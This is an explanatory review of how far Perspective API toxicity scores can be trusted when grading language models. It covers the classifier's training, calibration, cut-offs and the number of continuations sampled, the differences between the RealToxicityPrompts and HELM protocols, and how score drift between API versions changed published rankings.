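# How far language-model toxicity scores from Perspective API can be trusted

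## What Perspective API is and how it came to score language models

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. Researchers who build and test language models also adopted it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw will keep it running until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

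When researchers report that one language model is less toxic than another, they have often compared classifier scores for the two models' text without asking anyone to read it. To judge what such a comparison supports, readers first need to understand the classifier, which Jigsaw did not design for grading language models.

### What goes in and what comes out

A program sends the API a request containing the text to score, optionally its language, and a flag that tells Google not to store the text, as Google's *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments* documents. The API returns a score for each attribute the program requested.

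The main attribute is TOXICITY, and almost every "toxicity" figure for a language model rests on it. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody to leave the discussion. Five more attributes have production status, meaning that Jigsaw considers them ready for real use:

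- severe toxicity, for very hateful or aggressive comments
- identity attack, for hostility towards someone because of their identity
- insult
- profanity
- threat, for a stated intention to hurt someone

Jigsaw also lists a "sexually explicit" attribute, but it is not one of the six production attributes.

A Jigsaw slide hosted by Data Council gives an example. For "Shut up. You're an idiot!" it shows 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 each for insult and profanity, and 0.1 for threat. (An insult score of 0.4 seems low for a sentence that calls someone an idiot, so the numbers may only be illustrative.)

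In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a study of the API based on interviews and Jigsaw's documentation, Rieder and Skop (2021) stress that the score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive the attribute. It does not measure how bad a text is. The model is more confident that a text is toxic at 0.9 than at 0.6, but the text with the higher score may well be milder. Whether 0.9 also means that nine in ten readers would object depends on calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies.

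### How Jigsaw built the classifier

Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, which is why the definition of toxicity mentions leaving a discussion. It also concluded that human moderators cannot keep up with the volume of comments. Jigsaw meant the scores to help moderators sort comments, and its documentation advises against fully automated moderation.

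Jigsaw got the labels from crowd workers on the Crowdflower platform, who rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from the Wikipedia talk pages where editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The workers also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each comment contained insults, threats, profanity, identity-based attacks or sexual content, and Jigsaw trained further models on those answers.

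The workers' instructions did not quite match the public definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave. The instructions required only one of the two, so a worker could mark a rude remark as toxic while believing that nobody would leave over it. Because the model learned from those labels, its scores track something broader than what Jigsaw tells users it measures.

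Jigsaw has published a good deal of labelled data. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in that shut down in 2017. The Civil Comments texts appeared on roughly 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. The full training set of the production model is another matter. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, describe it as a proprietary corpus of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and Rieder and Skop could not establish its exact make-up. (The *Times* also shared 16 million comments together with its moderators' decisions. Jigsaw used those for a separate set of models, with attributes such as "likely to reject".)

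In 2020, when Gehman and colleagues used the API, the TOXICITY score came from a convolutional neural network. The network first replaced each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways had similar lists. It then slid small filters along the sequence, each responding to certain short combinations of words, and its last layer turned the responses into a score. The model had an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment would score higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. That is a strong result for ranking comments, but it doesn't show what score should separate toxic from non-toxic text, or how well the model performs on text that commenters didn't write, such as a language model's output.

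Word-based models have trouble with deliberate misspellings and with comments that mix languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, a multilingual transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). It works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position, the model scores candidate blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to those scores. This lets it learn its own word fragments instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary. It then halves the length of the sequence, passes it through the transformer layers and outputs a score for the text.

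The team first trained the network to fill in missing stretches of text, using about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and multilingual web pages. They then trained it on 38 million records labelled for toxicity, most of them in English.

Lees and colleagues report that the new model scored only slightly better than the existing API on their English test set, with an AUC of 0.977 against 0.974. The gain was much larger on comments from API traffic that mix languages, at 0.90 against 0.72. On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw put the new model into service for ten additional languages. It left English and the other existing languages on their old models, planning to move them later. In its list of publications, Jigsaw describes the transformer as the model used in the API, but doesn't say for which languages. It is therefore unclear from these documents which kind of network produced any English toxicity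 score from after 2021. Jigsaw also updated its models without publishing version numbers.

### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how readily language models produce toxic text, and what in their training data might explain it. They had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for human raters, so they used Perspective API. Their test has become the usual source of toxicity figures for language models.

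1. They started from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the documents into sentences and kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long.
2. They scored the sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each of four score ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. A plain random sample would have held very little toxic text, since only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or more.
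3. They cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the second half is the continuation that the human author wrote. After removing non-English text and very long prompts they had 99,016 prompts, which they scored again on their own: 21,744 were toxic (0.5 or higher) and 77,272 non-toxic.
4. They had each language model write 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, the smallest group that together holds 90% of the probability, so the 25 continuations differ.
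5. They scored every continuation with Perspective API. For a full run that comes to about 2.5 million scores per model.

The label "non-toxic prompt" can mislead, because at least 27,000 of these prompts, about a third, are the opening halves of sentences that the API scored as toxic overall. Half of the sampled sentences scored 0.5 or more by design, but only 22% of the prompts do, because the toxic part of a sentence usually sits in one half. These openings look harmless, but people on the web completed them in ways that made the whole sentence score as toxic, and a model that has learned to imitate web text will sometimes do the same.

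### Three ways to sum up the scores

Researchers reduce millions of scores to one number per model in three ways. Suppose there are N prompts with k continuations each, and sᵢⱼ is the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i.

*Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the k continuations of each prompt, averaged over the N prompts: (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ. It describes how high the worst of k continuations tends to score.

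*Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or higher. Gehman and colleagues introduced it alongside expected maximum toxicity and used k = 25 for both.

*Toxic fraction* is the share of all N × k continuations, regardless of prompt, that the classifier labels toxic, again usually with a cut-off of 0.5.

If a prompt has four continuations that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, its maximum toxicity is 0.6. The prompt counts toward toxicity probability because at least one continuation passes 0.5, and the toxic fraction is 1/4 because only one does. If all four continuations had scored 0.6, the maximum would still be 0.6 and the prompt would still count once toward toxicity probability, but the toxic fraction would be 1. Two models can therefore tie on expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability even though one writes toxic text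 four times as often.

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 from OpenAI, and a model named CTRL in two settings, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia-style text. They obtained these figures:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
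| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 means that for half of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of 25 continuations reached the cut-off, not that half of what it wrote was toxic. GPT-2 had almost the same toxicity probability, although the GPT-3 in this test had more than a thousand times as many parameters.

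The same study contains an early example of the "model B is less toxic" claim. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. They used Perspective API both to select the documents and to score the resulting model's output.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

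All five systems in the table are base models, which developers train only to continue text. Half a sentence from a web page is therefore the kind of input they handle, and the protocol mimics a realistic use such as autocomplete. Most people today instead use instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further, on example conversations and ratings of the models' answers, to follow requests and behave like assistants.

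An assistant given half a sentence may finish it, but it may also ask what the user wants, comment on the fragment or decline to continue. The API scores whatever the assistant writes. A polite question about an offensive fragment will probably get a low score, although it tells us little about what the model would have written had it continued the text. If an instruction-tuned model gets lower toxicity scores than its base model, the difference can therefore reflect both a change in what the model is inclined to write and a change in how it treats the task.

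### How widely researchers used it, and why

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to remove flagged text from training data in 29. Another 83 tested the API as a baseline against other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discourse for social science, and 18 were critiques. The total is probably too low, since the team could not obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers and found 12 more only by following citations from datasets. The breakdown by use is less certain than the total because the first author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a check assigned the same category about 80% of the time.

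Perspective API is used far more outside research. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. These figures are Jigsaw's own, and the uses are for moderation.

Researchers chose Perspective API largely because it was convenient. It was free and responded in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw raised the usage limit for those who asked. It needed no preparation of the text and returned a single number. Hartmann and colleagues add that Google's name, the collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation and adoption by the *New York Times* gave it credibility before anyone had validated it for research. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a large suite of language-model tests from 2023, had built the API in, anyone who wanted comparable numbers had to use it too. This account is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues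 base it on their reading of the literature and did not ask researchers for their reasons. They also cite work in which the API beat academic hate-speech classifiers on real-world data, though it did badly in absolute terms.

Rieder and Skop call Perspective API in many ways an exception among large companies' moderation tools, because Jigsaw published papers, code, datasets and its labelling instructions, and let outsiders probe the models directly. However, when they wrote, Jigsaw had published a model card (a standard summary of what a model does and how well) only for the English TOXICITY model, and they found no information on training data for most other languages. Still, critics learned much of what they know about the classifier's faults through the access Jigsaw gave them. Hartmann and colleagues, who are harsh about the tool, caution against taking the volume of criticism as evidence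 that it was worse than competitors that outsiders cannot inspect.

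## What a score means and which measurement choices change it

Jigsaw published enough about Perspective API for outsiders to argue over what its scores mean, mainly whether a score of 0.9 means that a text has a 90% chance of being toxic. The answer affects where researchers should set the cut-off for counting a text as toxic. The cut-off is one of several choices that can change a model's toxicity figure even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

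### Whether a score is a probability

Gehman and colleagues read the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw calibrated the model with isotonic regression. This method sorts labelled texts by the model's raw output and fits a curve that never falls as the output rises. The curve replaces each raw output with the share of nearby texts that are labelled toxic. If 90% of the texts near some raw output are labelled toxic, that output becomes a score of 0.9.

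Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real corpus. They interpret a score as the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming half of all texts are, and not as a direct measure of how common or severe toxicity is or how much annotators agree.

These positions are compatible. Isotonic regression does produce probabilities, but they hold for texts from the mix that Jigsaw used. In that mix, the texts that score about 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every non-toxic one. In a corpus where only 1% of texts are toxic, there are 99 non-toxic texts for each toxic one. For every nine toxic texts that score 0.9, 99 non-toxic texts will get the same score, so a text with that score has a 9/108, or about 8%, chance of being toxic.

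Bayes' rule gives the general result. If s is a score that is correct at 50% prevalence, and π is the share of toxic texts in the new corpus, then the probability that a text with that score is toxic is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

| Score | 50% of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

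The formula assumes that toxic texts in the new corpus have the same distribution of scores as toxic texts in Jigsaw's dataset, and likewise for non-toxic texts. That is a strong assumption for text written by language models, because Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments written by people.

Still, the calculation shows why models are hard to compare. If one model writes toxic text 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, a continuation that scores 0.9 is probably toxic about half the time when it comes from the first model and rarely when it comes from the second. The less often a model writes toxic text, the larger the share of false alarms among its flagged texts, so estimating its true rate requires correcting the raw count of flagged texts for classifier error.

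Jigsaw has also interpreted scores differently. According to Jigsaw's notes, reproduced in ModsysML's integration guide *Google*, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic, and a training comment was labeled 0.6 if six of ten raters tagged it as toxic. Under this interpretation, a score estimates the share of readers who would consider a text toxic rather than the chance that it belongs in the "toxic" class. Scores probably lost this meaning when Jigsaw rescaled them on a half-toxic dataset.

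Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that Jigsaw never published the full details of the rescaling. They believe Jigsaw mainly wanted 0.8 to remain a useful cut-off for moderators whenever it updated the model. That is a sensible goal for a moderation tool, but scores can meet it without being accurate probabilities on anyone else's data.

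Vidgen and colleagues also tested the scores against human judgement. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, and sampled 1,000 of them, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Five trained annotators labelled every tweet without seeing its score. The team then fitted a curve relating a tweet's score to the chance that most annotators labelled it toxic.

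A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. On tweets held out from the fitting, recalibration cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.25 to 0.06. Predicting 0.5 for every tweet would also give 0.25. The API still ranked the tweets fairly well, with an AUC of 0.899. Recalibration changes the probability assigned to each score without changing that ranking.

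These results support Hartmann and colleagues' view that raw scores overstate toxicity on ordinary text, but they also show that the simple Bayes correction can lower the scores too far. By the formula, a score of 0.7 means a probability of 0.2 only if about 10% of all the tweets were toxic. The true share was almost certainly much lower, so the formula would have given a probability below 0.2. Even in this sample, which contained far more high-scoring tweets than a random one, individual annotators marked only between 12 and 103 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic. A researcher who wants real probabilities has to label a sample of the text in question, and Vidgen and colleagues found that their estimates improved only slowly as they approached 1,000 labels.

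### Where to put the cut-off

Toxicity probability and toxic fraction both need a cut-off, and most language-model papers follow Gehman and colleagues in using 0.5. This is a natural choice for a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, because a text that scores exactly 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as not. But if only 1% of the texts in a corpus are toxic, the formula above gives a text with that score a 1% chance of being toxic, the same as a text drawn at random.

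Jigsaw suggests higher cut-offs than the one usually used for language models. In the notes that ModsysML reproduces, it recommends that social scientists who study harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. It recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for machine-learning researchers who filter toxic text out of their data, because lower cut-offs increase the potential for bias. It also says the model is uncertain when scores are between 0.3 and 0.7, and the usual cut-off for language models is in the middle of that range.

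Some researchers use a cut-off of 0.7, but Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report theirs. The choice can matter a lot when few texts get high scores. Vidgen and colleagues counted the toxic tweets among the about 3,700 sent to Ivan Lewis, a candidate, during the campaign. Two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplied the apparent abuse by five and changed when it seemed to happen. But for Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a cut-off of 0.8 gave roughly the same pattern over time as the recalibrated probabilities.

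A different cut-off can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that 10% of model A's continuations score between 0.5 and 0.7 and 1% score higher, while for model B the shares are 2% and 3%. The toxic fraction is 11% for A and 5% for B at a cut-off of 0.5, but 1% for A and 3% for B at a cut-off of 0.7. If a paper reports only one cut-off, readers can't tell whether another would change its ranking.

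Expected maximum toxicity needs no cut-off for classing continuations as toxic, but it averages scores even though equal differences in score don't mean equal differences in the probability that a text is toxic. In a corpus where 10% of texts are toxic, the Bayes formula shows that a rise in score from 0.2 to 0.4 increases that probability by about four percentage points, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it by about 29. An expected maximum toxicity of 0.5 is therefore not a 50% probability of any particular event.

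Gehman and colleagues define toxic text in some places as scoring above 0.5 and in others as scoring at least 0.5. Their code uses "above", according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). Readers can ignore this inconsistency because few texts will score exactly 0.5, so it should hardly change a result.

### What the annotators thought they were labelling

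No cut-off can fix a mismatch between the label and the concept. Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, but under its instructions to crowd workers, either one is enough. Rieder and Skop quote the instructions as covering a "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable comment" or one "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A comment that would make someone give up on sharing their perspective also qualified.

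Under this wording, even a polite remark counts as toxic if it might discourage someone from taking part, and "somewhat likely" is a lower threshold than "likely". Both differences should lead workers to label more comments toxic.

This may partly explain why Vidgen and colleagues' annotators found so little toxicity. They worked from the public definition, which was all the team had from Jigsaw, and every one of them judged tweets toxic less often than the scores implied. But they were also reading political tweets instead of comments on articles, and far fewer than half of those tweets were toxic. The experiment can't separate these causes.

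Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away as reliably as the definition implies. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, and an observational study in which toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees.

Asking whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion suits language models even less well, because a 20-token continuation of half a web sentence isn't part of a discussion. In practice, a high score mostly means that the continuation resembles comments that crowd workers found rude or off-putting. That is useful to know, but the score doesn't measure hate speech or harm to users, and papers that use it to measure either one need a separate argument for doing so.

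### How the number of continuations moves the result

Toxicity probability counts a prompt if any of its continuations passes the cut-off, so it rises with the number of attempts. If each continuation has probability p of scoring as toxic, the chance that at least one of k continuations does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2.7%, this gives:

| Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
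| 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

The 25-continuation figure matches GPT-3's published toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts. Under these assumptions, about one in 37 of GPT-3's continuations would score as toxic. Sampling only five continuations per prompt from the same model would give 0.13, and a reader who overlooked the smaller sample might conclude that the model had become much safer.

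The calculation assumes that the continuations of a prompt are independent and that p is the same for every prompt. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the model draws each continuation at random, but it fails if the settings make the model repeat itself, because five identical continuations give no more chances than one.

Prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic continuations. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five of their base models produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of". Most prompts are much less likely to produce toxic text.

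When rates vary across prompts, the same average rate gives a lower toxicity probability, because a prompt counts only once however many of its continuations are toxic. Suppose half the prompts have a rate of 5.4% and the other half a rate of zero. The average is still 2.7%, but toxicity probability with 25 continuations falls from 0.50 to 0.38. With five continuations, it falls only from 0.13 to 0.12.

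A reported toxicity probability of 0.50 with 25 continuations per prompt implies that, on average, at least 2.7% of continuations are toxic, and the rate could be far higher. If half the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did, the average rate would be 50%, and toxicity probability would be 0.50 for any number of continuations. Given just the 25-continuation figure, a reader can tell only that the 5-continuation figure would lie between 0.13 and 0.50.

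This problem may affect a comparison in the original study. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 while it writes. Because PPLM was so slow, they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt on 10,000 prompts, instead of 25 on the full set. On non-toxic prompts, they report a toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM and 0.23 for a GPT-2 they had trained further on low-toxicity documents.

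If the 0.17 was calculated directly from those 10 continuations, the figure for 25 could be between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how much the rates vary. PPLM's apparent lead could be due entirely to having fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation.

Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of continuations, since the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. Gehman and colleagues had five models each write 10,000 texts with no prompt, then repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from them. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. Most of the models exceeded 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

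Toxic fraction doesn't have this problem, because more continuations make the estimate more precise without raising or lowering it on average. It is the better choice for comparing studies with different sample sizes, provided the researchers count every continuation in the same way.

### How HELM differs from the original protocol

Many readers will meet RealToxicityPrompts through HELM, the multi-model benchmark from Stanford. HELM uses the same prompts and the same classifier, but its figures are not comparable with those from the original protocol. Pozzobon and colleagues, who also found that HELM's rankings changed when they scored its texts again, list the differences as they stood in early 2023:

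| | Original protocol | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 99,016 | 1,000 |
| Continuations per prompt | 25 | 5 |
| Default sampling | top-p 0.9 | top-p 1 and top-k 1 |
| Identical continuations | each one counts | count once in the toxic fraction |
| Score used | whole text | first span |
| Main metrics | expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability | toxic fraction |

Top-p limits the model to the most probable tokens that together cover a set share of the probability. The original protocol set that share at 90%, and a value of 1 removes the limit. Top-k restricts the model to the k most probable tokens, so with a value of 1 it always picks the most probable one. HELM sent its requests to many companies' models, and each company decided how its service treated the two settings. Where top-k took precedence, the five continuations would most likely have been identical.

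A later HELM release, HELM Classic version 0.4.0, may have behaved differently. Stanford's AIMS website lists its temperature as 0.9. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, and at 0.9 the continuations should normally vary, unless top-k still restricts the model to one token. According to the site, results from five continuations are not directly comparable with the original metrics.

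HELM's treatment of duplicates makes repetition matter more. If a model writes the same toxic text five times, HELM counts one toxic text but still divides by five, which gives 0.2 for a prompt where every continuation was toxic. If two models each write toxic text 10% of the time, one that varies its continuations gets a toxic fraction of about 10%, while one that writes the same continuation five times for each prompt gets 2%. Differences in how each company's service handles top-k could thus make one model's toxic fraction five times another's, even if both write toxic text equally often.

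Perspective API's response can include a summary score, which Google's *Get started with Perspective API* describes as the model's score for the comment, and span scores for parts of the text. Gehman and colleagues used the summary score, while HELM used the score of the first span. The two will usually be close for a continuation of one short sentence, but HELM can miss abuse that appears only in a later span.

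Most of these differences lower HELM's figures. HELM gives luminous-base, a model from Aleph Alpha, an expected maximum toxicity of 0.11 on one of its two groups of prompts and 0.18 on the other. The lowest figure among the five base models in the original study was 0.49. Luminous-base may well be less toxic than those models, but the gap doesn't establish that, because the protocols differ and the teams scored their texts at different times.

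HELM's figures are more useful for comparing models within HELM, since all of them are tested on the same prompts, but its smaller set of prompts makes the estimates noisier. With 1,000 prompts, a toxicity probability of 0.13 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little even before accounting for the uneven sampling.

### How much of the text the API scored

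Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this. They take the figure from a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings. ModsysML's copy of Jigsaw's notes doesn't support it. The notes describe the summary score as the overall score for the entire comment, and add that the API can score each sentence of a longer comment separately. The limit may still exist, since documentation can be wrong or out of date, but Jigsaw has not confirmed it.

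While the service runs, anyone with access to the API can test the claim by adding an insult to the end of harmless texts longer than 501 characters and comparing the scores before and after. If the score stays exactly the same for many such texts, the classifier is ignoring the ending.

The limit would make no difference to continuations from the original protocol, because twenty tokens of English come to roughly 80 characters, far below 501. It could matter a great deal for instruction-tuned models, which often answer in several paragraphs. If a reply opened politely and became abusive after the first hundred words, its score would cover only the polite opening.

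Continuation length can affect results even without a limit. A longer continuation gives the model more opportunities to write something offensive, but an insult surrounded by paragraphs of neutral text may raise the overall score less. The net effect is hard to predict, so figures for 20-token and 200-token continuations aren't directly comparable.

Scores also depend on whether researchers include the prompt in the text they score. The original protocol scores the continuation alone. If the prompt begins a slur or an insult and the model completes it with ordinary words, the continuation can look harmless by itself. Scoring the two together would catch this, but it would also attribute a human's toxic words to the model.

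### What a paper needs to state

For readers to interpret a toxicity figure, the paper behind it has to give these details:

- the metric, the attribute, and whether the score covers the whole text or a span
- the cut-off, if the metric uses one, and how the researchers divided prompts into toxic and non-toxic
- which prompts they used and how many
- the number of continuations per prompt, their maximum length, and how duplicates count
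- the sampling settings, including temperature, top-p and top-k, and whether every model's provider applied them in the same way
- whether the scored text included the prompt, and whether anything cut it short
- the date of scoring, because Jigsaw did not announce every model update and users could not request an earlier version
- any human labels that the researchers used to check or recalibrate the scores

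If a paper omits either its cut-off or its number of continuations, readers usually can't compare its scores with another paper's. Omitting the temperature is less serious if the paper compares its own models under the same conditions.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers also release the continuations, their scores and the code. Readers can then apply a different cut-off, or draw five continuations from each set of 25 to see what a smaller study would have reported. Neither requires running the model again or sending anything to the API.

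## Which version of the classifier produced the score

Perspective API may now score the same GPT-2 continuation differently than it did in 2020, because Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier while researchers were publishing results from it. If a model tested in 2023 has a lower toxicity score than one tested in 2020, the model may be less toxic, the classifier may have started giving lower scores, or both may be true.

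### How updates reached users

Jigsaw was open about the retraining. In a press release from when the API was handling 500 million requests a day, it committed to working with partners and academics to "continuously train and retrain our models". But users had no reliable way to tell when it had happened. The API has no version number that a program can request, so nobody can go back to an earlier model, and Jigsaw publishes no full changelog. It announces some changes in a Google Group, but Pozzobon and colleagues point out that it also told the group it could not notify users of every model update and that scores might change unannounced. They could not work out how Jigsaw chose which updates to announce.

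Unlike Perspective API, Wikimedia's ORES service, which estimated how likely a Wikipedia edit was to be damaging, returned the model's version number with every score. In *new models coming to ores notes august 19th 2016* (2016), Wikimedia warned users about a coming update and showed its effect on one edit. Version 0.1.1 gave the edit a 0.29 probability of being damaging, and version 0.1.2 would give it 0.18. A researcher who had stored the version numbers would know that these two scores were not comparable. A Perspective API user can record the date of each score, but can't tell from the dates whether the model changed between them.

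### What happened to RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the drift in scores by sending the RealToxicityPrompts texts to the API again in February 2023, about two and a half years after Gehman and colleagues published the original scores. The texts had not changed, so any difference had to come from the classifier.

The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for the prompts and from 0.38 to 0.28 for the human-written continuations.

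In both their April 2023 preprint and the version published at the EMNLP conference that December, Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but the counts in their table give 46%. Hartmann and colleagues repeat the incorrect 49%.

The full sentences moved even more. Gehman and colleagues had drawn 25,000 from each of four score ranges:

| Toxicity score of the full sentence | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
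|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Half of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts scored 0.5 or more in 2020, but a quarter did in 2023, and the number in the top range fell by almost four-fifths. A paper that describes the dataset as an even mix of toxic and non-toxic sentences is relying on the 2020 scores.

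The API's other attributes changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues compared the prompts' old and new scores using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For toxicity the distance was 0.097, about the same as the fall in the average score, which fits a general downward shift. The distance was 0.093 for profanity, but 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat. Papers that report severe toxicity or threat are therefore even harder to compare across years.

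### Why new scores and old prompt labels don't mix

Researchers usually report RealToxicityPrompts results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. The labels that put each prompt in one group or the other come from the 2020 scores. Someone who tests a model in 2023 will normally score its continuations with the 2023 classifier but sort them by the 2020 labels. To see what this does, Pozzobon and colleagues calculated results for the five base models in the original study in three ways:

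1. with the published scores for both prompts and continuations
2. with new scores for the continuations and the published labels for the prompts
3. with new scores for both

Rescoring only the continuations lowered expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability in both groups. Relabelling the prompts as well raised both metrics again, especially for toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues consider the usual mixture of new continuation scores and old prompt labels incorrect, because it makes models look less toxic than they would if one version of the classifier scored everything.

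Relabelling the prompts can raise the results in both groups even when no continuation's score has changed. Suppose that 20 prompts are labelled "toxic" and 80 "non-toxic". Ten of the toxic prompts lead to an expected maximum toxicity of 0.4 and the other ten to 0.2, so the toxic group averages 0.3. The non-toxic group averages 0.1. A new version of the classifier then relabels the ten prompts at 0.2 as non-toxic. The toxic group's average rises to 0.4 because only the prompts at 0.4 remain. The non-toxic group's average rises to about 0.11 because the added prompts are above its previous average. The average over all 100 prompts is 0.14 before and after the change.

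The same thing happens in HELM. Relabelling the prompts while holding the rescored continuations fixed raises expected maximum toxicity for all 37 models, in both groups. For text-curie-001, an OpenAI model, the toxic fraction on toxic prompts was 0.107 in HELM's published results. It fell to 0.090 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, and rose to 0.128 when they also relabelled the prompts.

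Still, old prompt labels distort results less than old continuation scores do. If a researcher gives every model the same prompts and scores all the continuations together, the comparison between models is fair even if some of the labels are out of date. But the name of the "toxic" group becomes misleading. The newer classifier labels thousands of its prompts non-toxic, so the group's result understates how toxic the models' continuations are when the newer classifier does label the prompt toxic. A comparison between two papers is not valid if one used the 2020 labels and the other relabelled the prompts.

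### How HELM's ranking changed

HELM's developers add models over time and keep the existing results, so its ranking can combine scores from several versions of the API. In April 2023, when HELM had been public for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in HELM version 0.2.2.

On toxic prompts, toxic fraction changed for 13 models and expected maximum toxicity for 18. As a result, 24 ranks changed on the first metric and 21 on the second. Text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction, where first is least toxic. On expected maximum toxicity, it went from 34th to 23rd. A model from Anthropic fell five places because its toxic fraction rose from 0.093 to 0.095. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places even though its own stayed at 0.101, because models that had ranked below it moved up.

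The ranks changed much more than the scores. Averaging the absolute changes in Pozzobon and colleagues' table gives about 0.002 for toxic fraction and 0.004 for expected maximum toxicity. They report averages of 0.018 and 0.041, which are probably ten times too high. The 0.018 can't be right, because the largest change in toxic fraction in their table is 0.017, for text-curie-001.

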